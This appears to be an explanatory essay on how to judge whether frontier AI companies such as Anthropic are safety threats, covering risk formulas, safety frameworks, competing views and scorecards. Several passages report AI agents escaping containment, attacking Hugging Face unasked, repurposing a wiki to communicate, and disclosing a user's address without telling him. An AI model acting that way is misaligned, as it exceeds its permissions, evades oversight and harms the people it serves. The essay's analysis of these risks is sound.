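# How to judge whether an AI company is a safety threat, and when public opposition to it is justified

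## What it means to call an AI company a safety threat

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude chatbot, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after the largest share sale on record, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The same day, more than 100 people rallied outside its headquarters over fears that artificial intelligence could threaten humanity. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported around four arrests.

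Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Investors, regulators and campaigners all have reasons to ask how dangerous such companies are, and they reach very different answers. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words to answer different questions. Little of it comes from ignorance of the warnings. Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

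### Three questions

Is the company dangerous? Is it doing wrong? May outsiders oppose it, and by what means?

Whether a company is dangerous is a factual question about how likely harm is and how bad it would be. A company can be dangerous without being at fault. A laboratory that studies deadly viruses is dangerous even with excellent staff, and few people think the staff do wrong by working there. Whether a company is doing wrong also depends on things like what its managers knew, what they promised, whether the people who bear the risk agreed to it, and what would have happened otherwise. A developer that concealed bad test results for a fairly harmless model would be doing wrong without being much of a danger.

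Whether opposition is permissible depends heavily on the act. A person can cancel a subscription without proving that the company is dangerous, but someone who blocks a doorway owes the people inside a better reason. Even when a company is very dangerous, not every act against it is legitimate.

Claims about danger and accusations of wrongdoing got mixed together in the week of Anthropic's listing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September, told a crowd of protesters that "this technology is threatening our lives". His claim was about danger, and more about the technology than about one company. An open letter published that week accused Anthropic of wrongdoing, calling on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". Hindustan Times reported both in *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Someone could accept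 either claim and reject the other, and would still have to decide what the protesters were entitled to do.

Calling a company a safety threat means claiming that its conduct or products create a substantial risk of serious harm to people who have not agreed to bear that risk. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the words have different meanings in the fields they come from, and "threat" comes from security. In security, a threat is often an adversary, but a company can be a safety threat even if everyone in it wishes the public well.

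### Hazards, safeguards and what remains

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts guided, defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Risk combines the probability and severity of a harm. A safeguard is a measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. If a model can coach an amateur through building a biological weapon, making that help available is a hazard, and a filter that blocks the relevant answers is a safeguard.

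Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, the risk before safeguards, from residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries use both concepts to judge their systems. Residual risk is what matters to someone living near a chemical plant, and it is the natural measure of whether an AI company is dangerous.

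Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage, and each law that uses the term sets its own thresholds. Companies also define the term for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses it for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the company addresses other harms in other policies. A developer can therefore truthfully report that its catastrophic risk is low even if its products help many fraudsters.

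A rough formula puts the pieces together:

**Residual risk = C × F × S**

C is the chance over some period, such as a year, that a company's system can cause serious harm, F is the chance that the safeguards fail when they are needed, and S is the severity of the harm. The figures below are invented, with S set to 1 for both companies.

| | C: system can cause serious harm | F: safeguards fail | C × F |
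|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Company B | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

Company A has a more capable model and good safeguards, while Company B has a weaker model and poor safeguards. A is five times as dangerous as B before safeguards, but the two are nearly equal after them. Their reputations would probably still differ widely. People who follow news of alarming capabilities would fear A and people who read safety policies would fear B, because each group would be looking at only one column of the table.

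The ranking also depends on differences in failure rates that an outsider would struggle to detect. If A's safeguards fail 30 per cent of the time instead of 20, its risk rises to 0.030, two thirds above B's.

Rearranging the formula shows how much protection each company needs. If society would tolerate a risk of 0.010, A's safeguards may fail at most 10 per cent of the time and B's at most 50 per cent. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) bases a management method on this relation. The risk tolerance and the level of a risk indicator, such as capability, together set the minimum level of control. It adds that few measures exist against the gravest risks, so in practice developers stay within a tolerance mainly by limiting what their models can do.

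Multiplying three numbers hides several difficulties. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which uses a similar equation (hazard times exposure times vulnerability), warns that its multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". The factors in the table also interact. A more capable model may be better at getting around its safeguards, in which case F rises with C. C also combines what a model can do with whether anyone tries to do it.

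Severity is the weakest part of the example. If the worst that A's model could do is ten times as bad as the worst that B's could do, A's risk becomes 0.20 against B's 0.018, and they are no longer nearly tied. If the possible harms include human extinction, S becomes so large that almost any chance above zero outweighs everything else, and the argument depends on whether that chance is real at all. This is one reason people who agree about a company's safeguards can still disagree completely about whether it is a threat.

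The formula also leaves open how much risk is "substantial". Ziosi and colleagues cite figures from two other industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear power, a yearly risk of death per plant above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model performance that trigger extra precautions. These thresholds track something close to C but give little information about F or S. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the alternative, in which developers estimate the risk itself, compare it with a fixed limit, and add safety measures until the estimate falls below the limit. This requires estimates good enough to compare with a limit, which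 are hard to produce at present.

### What the companies publish

Outsiders get most of their information about C and F from the developers. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them, typically written as if-then commitments. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these cover threat models, test results and safeguards, as system cards do, but add a judgement of the overall risk and the company's reasons for carrying on.

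Those judgements come as words such as "low" and "very low", which nobody can put into a formula, and they are open to dispute. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report which argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR had access to some non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk may still have been very low.

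A company can also have a safeguard but fail to use it. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological-weapons requests in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. For those conversations, this safeguard's failure rate was 100 per cent. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the effect on total risk may have been modest. But anyone who had checked only that Anthropic had such a filter would have underestimated the failure rate. The public knows of the lapse because Anthropic disclosed it, and similar lapses at less forthcoming companies would be harder to find.

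Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human involvement, would make both columns harder to fill in. CBS News notes that AI can't do this yet, but Anthropic told investors that a model's flaws could pass into later models and be hard to detect, and that new models could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. In the formula, C could rise quickly, and F with it.

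Anthropic's policy gives one idea of where the danger zone begins. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

### Compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk a company adds by acting, compared with what would happen if it did not act. The idea became prominent in the argument over open models. Anyone can download the weights of these models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the developer cannot recall them afterward. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much open models add to the risk of misuse beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and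 biological weapons, and found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed the added risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines. It also cautions that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm follows later.

The calculation can also be done for a whole company, again with invented numbers. Company A has a residual risk of 0.020. If it closed, its customers would move to rivals, whose combined risk would rise by 0.015, so A's marginal risk is 0.005. If the rivals had worse safeguards and their risk rose by 0.030, A's marginal risk would be minus 0.010, and the world would be safer with A in business. The result depends on a guess about what the rivals would do, and the company making the argument has an interest in that guess.

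A's residual risk is 0.020 throughout. A company that says "If we stopped, somebody worse would take our place" may have a good answer to the charge of doing wrong, but it has more or less conceded that it is dangerous.

The choice of baseline also affects how risky a model appears. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the baseline moves up with each comparison and total risk grows without anyone noticing. If each release is 10 per cent riskier than the last, no single increase looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was.

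One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves its critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Under a literal reading, a model could leave that category because a rival released an equally dangerous one. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. The company commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk that already exists. It also commits to getting approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

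### A dangerous model, a dangerous company, a dangerous industry

While a model is dangerous because of what it can do or tends to do, a company is dangerous because of how it handles its models, including those it never sells. This handling includes whether its filters run, whether thieves could steal the weights, and whether managers listen to bad news. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* lists safety culture and management among the sources of what it calls systemic hazards. Careful handling can make a company with a dangerous model fairly safe, and company B is an example of the opposite.

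An industry can be dangerous even when none of its members stands out. If ten companies each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious harm in a given year, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 18 per cent. Closing any one of them would reduce that chance only to about 17 per cent, so each could correctly say that its own departure would change little.

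Anthropic reasons along these lines in its current policy. An earlier version committed the company to reducing the absolute risk of its own models to acceptable levels whatever others did. The company now argues that the risk to society depends on many developers, and that if a careful one paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore says it cannot commit unilaterally to the standards it recommends for the whole industry, and it keeps building while it argues for common rules. Some of the protesters outside its offices also treated the danger as larger than one company, but they took this as a reason for every company to stop one line of work. KQED reported that they called on Anthropic and other AI companies to ban recursive self-improvement.

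## The main views on whether AI companies are dangerous

Some people who call an AI company a safety threat think that company is careless, while others want every company to stop the same line of work. Most of the public argument involves five views, and people often hold more than one. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an index that grades each company's safety practices, but its director of policy, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on all the companies together in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026).

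### Building frontier AI is itself the threat

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, he said, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He objects to what the company is trying to build, and he expects the race to force it to take shortcuts later.

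People who share this view argue roughly as follows:

1. Frontier developers are training AI systems to do AI research, and may succeed within a few years.
2. Once they succeed, development will move too fast, and rely too heavily on AI systems, for people to check it.
3. Nobody has a reliable way to give such systems safe goals. A system far more capable than people, with the wrong goals, could kill everyone.
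4. Competition stops any one company from going slowly enough, however conscientious its staff.

So building towards such systems is the threat, and a company cannot remove it by behaving well.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, presented the first two premises to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about even odds that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. He said that people now direct AI systems much as managers direct employees. After automation, they would be more like the board of a company whose entire staff is AI, and they would depend on explanations written by AI to know what was happening. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of about a thousand OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Kokotajlo expects automated research to involve swarms hundreds of times larger.

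Some evidence supports the first premise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce research results about 20 per cent of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. But reproducing somebody else's result is easier than deciding what to investigate, so progress on the benchmark probably overstates progress towards full automation.

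The argument depends most on its third premise, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in an AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it, and many different sets of goals could produce the same good scores. The differences appear later, when the system has options it never had in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Liking sweet food helped our ancestors because sugar provided energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Similarly, they argue, a system much more capable than people would pursue whatever odd goals it had ended up with and take the resources people live on, and nobody would get a second try. If they are right, the danger is the same whichever company builds the system.

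People who hold this view disagree about what to ban. The organisers of the rally at Anthropic's offices want to ban the use of any model stronger than today's to help build its successor. On their website, Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives*, they concede that this would only stop progress from getting faster, and say that a full, coordinated pause would be better. Andrea Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down does nothing about the danger. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide and leave other AI alone. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to frontier development. Members of Stop AI, who blocked Anthropic's entrance on the day of its listing, also hold this view.

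In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), objects that people who reason this way treat the odds of disaster as fixed. He thinks the odds depend on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. Earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had also accused the pessimists of tacitly assuming that an AI system would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that this is a conclusion the pessimists argue for at length.

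A more modest reply does not depend on certainty about how such systems would behave. Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, accepts that Anthropic's staff know the problem is hard and work hard on it. But he thinks it may be so hard that their whole strategy fails, and that founders are notoriously optimistic about their own plans. Coxon puts the burden of proof on the companies. In his resignation thread, printed in Croatian by Dalmacija Danas in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he wrote that anyone who tries to solve the problem quickly should first be extraordinarily sure that no better path exists.

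That reply is stronger than the claim that disaster is certain, because it holds even if the third premise is quite doubtful. Experiments on present models are unlikely to settle that premise. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the trouble to appear only when a system is far more powerful than today's models, so they give little weight to good behaviour now. This also leaves them with little evidence that could persuade anyone else. A reader who answered Raemon's post wondered what could convince outsiders if Anthropic's own models showed no sign of bad goals.

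Another objection is that other countries, such as China, might continue even if the United States stopped. Ban RSI answers that somebody has to move first, and that an American lead is hard to keep. The campaign says a small start-up broke into Anthropic's Slack, the company's internal messaging system, in 12 hours. If true, this is a reason to doubt that racing protects the United States, but it gives no reason to expect China to stop.

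### Each company should be judged by its own conduct

Outside evaluators and people who compile scorecards (independent published ratings of companies' safety practices) assume that companies take different precautions, that those differences affect how much harm their systems do, and that outsiders can see enough of the differences to compare companies. They conclude that each company should be judged on its own record, because a blanket verdict on the industry is unfair to the careful companies and makes the careless ones harder to identify.

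Some of the differences between companies are easy to find. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported on how ten chatbots responded to users planning violent attacks. According to The New Republic, Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help and the only one that tried to talk the user out of it. That difference matters a great deal to a possible victim. But the test covered one kind of misuse, and a company could do well on it while leaving its models easy to steal.

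People who judge a company by its conduct also look at accidents differently. By early September AI agents had evaded containment and taken unauthorised actions in three major incidents, and many reports called the agents "rogue". Glyn Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objected that the word makes software sound like a person and obscures other important issues. Someone judging conduct would ask who built the test environment, who was watching it, and how soon the company told anyone. Moody writes that in one incident OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and that the company seems to have known about it for many months before it became public. If so, the company was at fault for not disclosing it sooner, whatever one thinks of the agents.

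Coxon's resignation shows the limits of ranking companies against each other. He saw differences between Anthropic and OpenAI but still condemned both. Even the safest company in a ranking may not be safe enough. In the invented example from the previous section, a company with a risk of 0.020 is unacceptable if society would tolerate only 0.010, even if all its rivals are at 0.050.

Evaluators can reply that they don't have to stop at ranking companies. When METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low, it asked whether the evidence supported the claim, without comparing Anthropic with its rivals. An evaluator can also fail every company. The third premise is a harder problem, because outsiders still depend mostly on what the companies publish. One attempt to fix this is to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access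 to its models and staff. Anthropic committed in September to admitting them.

### A careful company at the frontier lowers the risk

Anthropic's founders gave a third answer when they set up the company:

1. Several companies and governments can build powerful AI, and will do so whatever one company decides.
2. The size of the risk depends largely on how carefully they do it.
3. A careful company that competes at the frontier can make the others more careful.
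4. Its influence is greatest when it leads, and leading takes a great deal of money.

A careful company therefore lowers the total risk by competing, and its commercial success is good for safety.

Amodei calls the third premise a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can copy, gives the public detailed analyses of the risks, and competes for staff on its reputation. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. Good habits could plausibly spread this way, but the evidence is one executive's account of his own company.

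The fourth premise appears in the prospectus that Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public. In a passage that Ban RSI reprints, Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps build the next, which it believes is "one of the most significant structural advantages in frontier intelligence". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

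Amodei has become more worried about that process. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He said he had changed his mind because AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and because in the attack on Hugging Face a swarm of agents had gone after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

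He proposed three steps: companies would host embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. In November he went further and outlined legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable". By then he and the protesters agreed that companies should not fully automate AI research, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic should hold back before the others do.

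*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz's response to the November essay, grants that the race to the top is real but argues that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, induces others to race towards it too. If Anthropic's best practices are still far from good enough, as Mowshowitz believes, the good example does not justify the racing it induces. Raemon suspects that OpenAI would be less committed to recursive self-improvement if Anthropic were less so.

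Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the other developers would together create a yearly risk of 0.050 if the careful company did not exist, and that the company's own systems add 0.020. If the company's only effect on the others is to make them safer by example, it must cut their risk by 40 per cent, to 0.030, to keep the total at 0.050. If its competition also raises their risk by 20 per cent, to 0.060, its example must cut that by half. A company can therefore set a fairly good example and still leave the world worse off, though a smaller or safer company would not need to reduce the others' risk by as much.

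Amodei concedes that leading accelerates the field, but he answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that means giving something up, but says that at other times it doesn't. None of this shows how large either effect is. Amodei also says that the race to the top works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. This weakens the fourth premise, because if a close second could do nearly as much good, the case for spending whatever it takes to stay first is not very strong.

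The *Los Angeles Times* raised a simpler doubt about whether good intentions survive a stock market listing. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* cites Google, which went public under the motto "Don't be evil" and seven years later faced charges from the US trade regulator over users' privacy. But Google's history does not predict Anthropic's, especially as Anthropic has an unusual structure meant to protect its mission.

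### The extraordinary dangers are overstated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known scholarly case for calm about AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think people can stay in control of it with the kinds of tools they have used for other inventions. They would also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word does not mean that AI is trivial.

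Narayanan and Kapoor argue first that inventions change the world slowly, because people have to turn them into products, organisations have to adopt the products, and workers have to rearrange their work around them. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and production lines. Adoption is even slower in hospitals and other places where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A capable system can do large-scale damage only if it has the means to act, and companies have good reason not to give control of anything important to a system that hasn't proved reliable.

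They also think that developers are often poorly placed to protect people. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a shop from a fraudster, so email filters and banks are better placed to stop the fraud. They conclude that society has time to adapt, and that governments should build resilience through existing regulators, better incident reporting and stronger defences. They believe that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and make things worse.

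Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his part in developing modern AI, has different reasons for doubt. He argues that language models lack a working understanding of the physical world and cannot plan well, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. His first claim would be wrong if language models became able to do most intellectual work, but much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption could still be true. LeCun now runs a start-up built on a rival approach, so he has a commercial stake in the question, as Amodei does.

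The events of 2026 challenge both parts of the normal-technology argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without permission, and withholding authority from unreliable systems does not help much against a system that breaks in. AI research also takes place mostly inside the developers, which can use a new system without waiting for hospitals or factories to change their habits. The slow spread of AI through the economy might therefore be a poor guide to how fast AI can improve AI. The essay *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* describes its writer's change of mind. He had grown sceptical after using the models regularly, because he found them bad at writing and thinking. After a summer of mathematical breakthroughs and AI break-ins, he wanted voters to take control from the companies.

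Defenders of the normal view can point out that Amodei himself accepts that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. Computer security specialists also know how to study and fix failures like a break-out from a badly secured test. Sceptics can check Amodei's warning about the botnet, because he named a specific period, March to September 2027. If nothing of the sort happens by the end of that period, it will count against his judgement of speed, though better safeguards could also explain it.

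In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy group, break the case for pacing into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. The case needs all three, so a sceptic can reject any one of them. Fist and Khan stress that a slowdown could hold back new medicines and other benefits, but they still want the government to start taking modest preparatory steps that it would have little reason to regret if the danger turned out to be small.

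The US administration's case against restraint is separate from these views. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He also said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the country needed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. These remarks amount to an argument that AI will determine which country is the most powerful, that a slowdown would help China, and that political leaders can deal with dangers as they arise. This argument doesn't depend on the dangers being small, so someone who thinks extinction quite likely could accept it, and someone who fully agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could still reject it.

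The administration has not always opposed restraint. In June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Miotti reports that Vice President Vance told companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein. Amodei writes that a later White House accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

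Miotti argues that a superintelligence nobody can control would threaten every country, including the one that won the race to build it. Supporters of the race can point out that China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering", which is a fair reason for mistrust. But if Miotti is right about control, winning would still be a disaster, and mistrust is a reason to look for agreements that each side can check.

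### The harm is already happening

Supporters of the fifth view start with the people AI products have already hurt. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues expressed an early version of this view in March 2023, when they replied to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wrote that the harms of AI were real and present, and came from the actions of the people and companies deploying it.

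One argument that AI companies are a safety threat now rests on modest premises and requires no forecasts. According to this argument, the companies sell products that harm some users, displace some workers, burden people who live near data centres, and serve militaries and intelligence agencies. Many of the people affected never agreed to this or didn't know enough to agree, and lawmakers who worry about catastrophe do not address these harms.

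The New Republic makes this case about users. It describes people whom chatbots have led into delusions or persuaded to follow fatal medical advice, and cites a Reuters report that Meta had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta's newer agent, Muse, reportedly accepted a low offer for something a user was selling and, without telling him, gave the buyer his home address. Anthropic told investors that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood". The company hopes that people who like Claude at home will press for it at work, so the magazine judges that its consumers have become test subjects in a public health experiment. New AI laws in California and New York do little for them because legislators wrote both with catastrophe in mind.

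Other harms affect people who may never use a chatbot. Amodei lists serious economic disruption among the risks of his own technology. Voters in several places backed limits on new data centres in the November elections. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations. The people targeted by those operations didn't consent to them, though a supporter might call the operations a public service.

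This evidence shows that harm occurs, but most of it consists of individual cases, so it is weak evidence of how much harm there is. Some of the users might have come to harm without a chatbot, and products from much smaller companies could cause many of the same injuries. The evidence therefore supports rules for AI products more strongly than it supports the claim that frontier developers in particular are a threat.

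Those who fear extinction also object on grounds of scale, since a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far more than anyone attributes to chatbots today. Holders of the fifth view can reply that the 1 per cent is a guess, and that multiplying a guess by eight billion can justify almost anything. They can also deny that anyone has to choose between the two concerns. The New Republic calls for a federal law requiring companies to disclose which safety tests and audits they complete before a release, and making them liable for harm afterwards. Both measures would also be useful against a catastrophe.

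### Is talk of extinction marketing?

Many people who hold the last two views are suspicious of claims that AI could cause human extinction, but they draw opposite conclusions about opposing the companies. Those who think AI is a normal technology see little reason for extraordinary opposition, while those who care most about present harms think the companies deserve more opposition and that talk of extinction distracts from it.

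One version of the charge is that a company calls its product dangerous to advertise how powerful it is. Quartz read *The Adolescence of Technology* as partly a "positioning statement", and Alberto notes that some people took the September essay for a ploy ahead of the share sale. Another version is that the aim is to win rules that favour the biggest companies, and critics of Coxon told reporters that his exit was part of a coordinated plot to do this. A third is that fears of an AI apocalypse distract from present harms, just as AI's promoters hope. The *Los Angeles Times* made this claim in its introduction to a column by Michael Hiltzik.

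Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. His departure from Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested is some evidence for this, though he still has a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI shares. In his thread he said that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully in public and express fear in private, which is the opposite of what a publicity campaign would produce.

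Two of his former colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. These statements are unlikely to be marketing, especially Hubinger's about the lack of a plan.

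People outside the AI companies also worry about this, and did so before the present boom. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Only about 17 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and people who worry about the subject may have been keener to answer. Still, most respondents had no shares in AI companies that would give them a financial reason to exaggerate the danger.

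Companies must disclose serious risks to investors, so the warning in Anthropic's prospectus is poor evidence either that the warning is a sales pitch or that Anthropic is unusually honest. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

On this evidence, the fear is mostly sincere. But sincere people can be mistaken, and a company can profit from a fear its staff really feel. The charge that the fear is marketing is more convincing when aimed at particular uses of it. If a company cites the risk of extinction to support a rule that would also burden its smaller rivals, we should ask whether the rule would reduce that risk, which doesn't depend on what anyone at the company believes.

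### Where the five views part

The most important disagreements for judging a company are over what evidence about a single company can show, what effects its commercial success has, and what outsiders are justified in doing about it. The table gives the typical position of each view on these questions, though people who hold the same view don't always agree.

| View | Evidence about one company | Its commercial success | What outsiders may do |
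|---|---|---|---|
| Building frontier AI is the threat | Matters little, because a careful company is still building the dangerous thing | Pays for a faster race | Press for a ban that covers every company; a few accept breaking the law |
| Judge each company by its conduct | Matters most | Helps or harms, depending on the company | Reward good records and put pressure on bad ones |
| A careful company lowers the risk | Matters, because the case depends on the company really being careful | Gives the careful company influence | Push for common rules and avoid handing the lead to someone worse |
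| The extraordinary dangers are overstated | Shows ordinary faults with ordinary remedies | Much as in other industries | Use the courts, regulators and the market |
| The harm is already happening | Shows injuries that the company should answer for | Spreads the harm to more people | Sue, boycott, and vote against data centres |

A bad incident at Anthropic would weaken the third view most, because its holders rely most on one company being careful, and would hardly affect the first. Coxon told reporters outside Anthropic's offices that it "literally doesn't matter" whether people invest in the company, because the thing to stop is recursive self-improvement (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*). Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and shares Coxon's fear, thought the IPO did matter because public shareholders could push the company to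 protect its lead.

The size of the danger does not by itself settle what outsiders may do. Amodei and Coxon both believe AI could end in catastrophe, and Amodei has said he agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees. Yet Amodei runs Anthropic and Coxon has joined the protests outside it, largely because they disagree about whether the world is safer with Anthropic competing to build AI.

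## What scorecards and company disclosures show

The fullest scorecard for comparing AI companies' conduct is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic ranked first in the fourth edition, which came out in July, with a C+.

### How the institute makes its index

The institute first chose nine companies based on an April leaderboard of model performance and on who was still investing in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although the company no longer had a model in the top ten.

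They then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment (6 indicators):** whether the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders test them before release.
- **Current harms (9):** safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, the handling of serious incidents, and military use.
- **Safety frameworks (4):** how well the company's published policy identifies, measures and treats risks, and who is in charge of it.
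- **Existential safety (4):** plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability (4):** the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing (10):** openness about models, incidents and extreme risks, along with voluntary commitments and lobbying.

Most of the evidence comes from public sources such as system cards, policies, research papers and news reports. On 20 April the Future of Life Institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, mainly about things they seldom publish, such as whistleblowing rules and financial ties to outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack didn't affect the grades.

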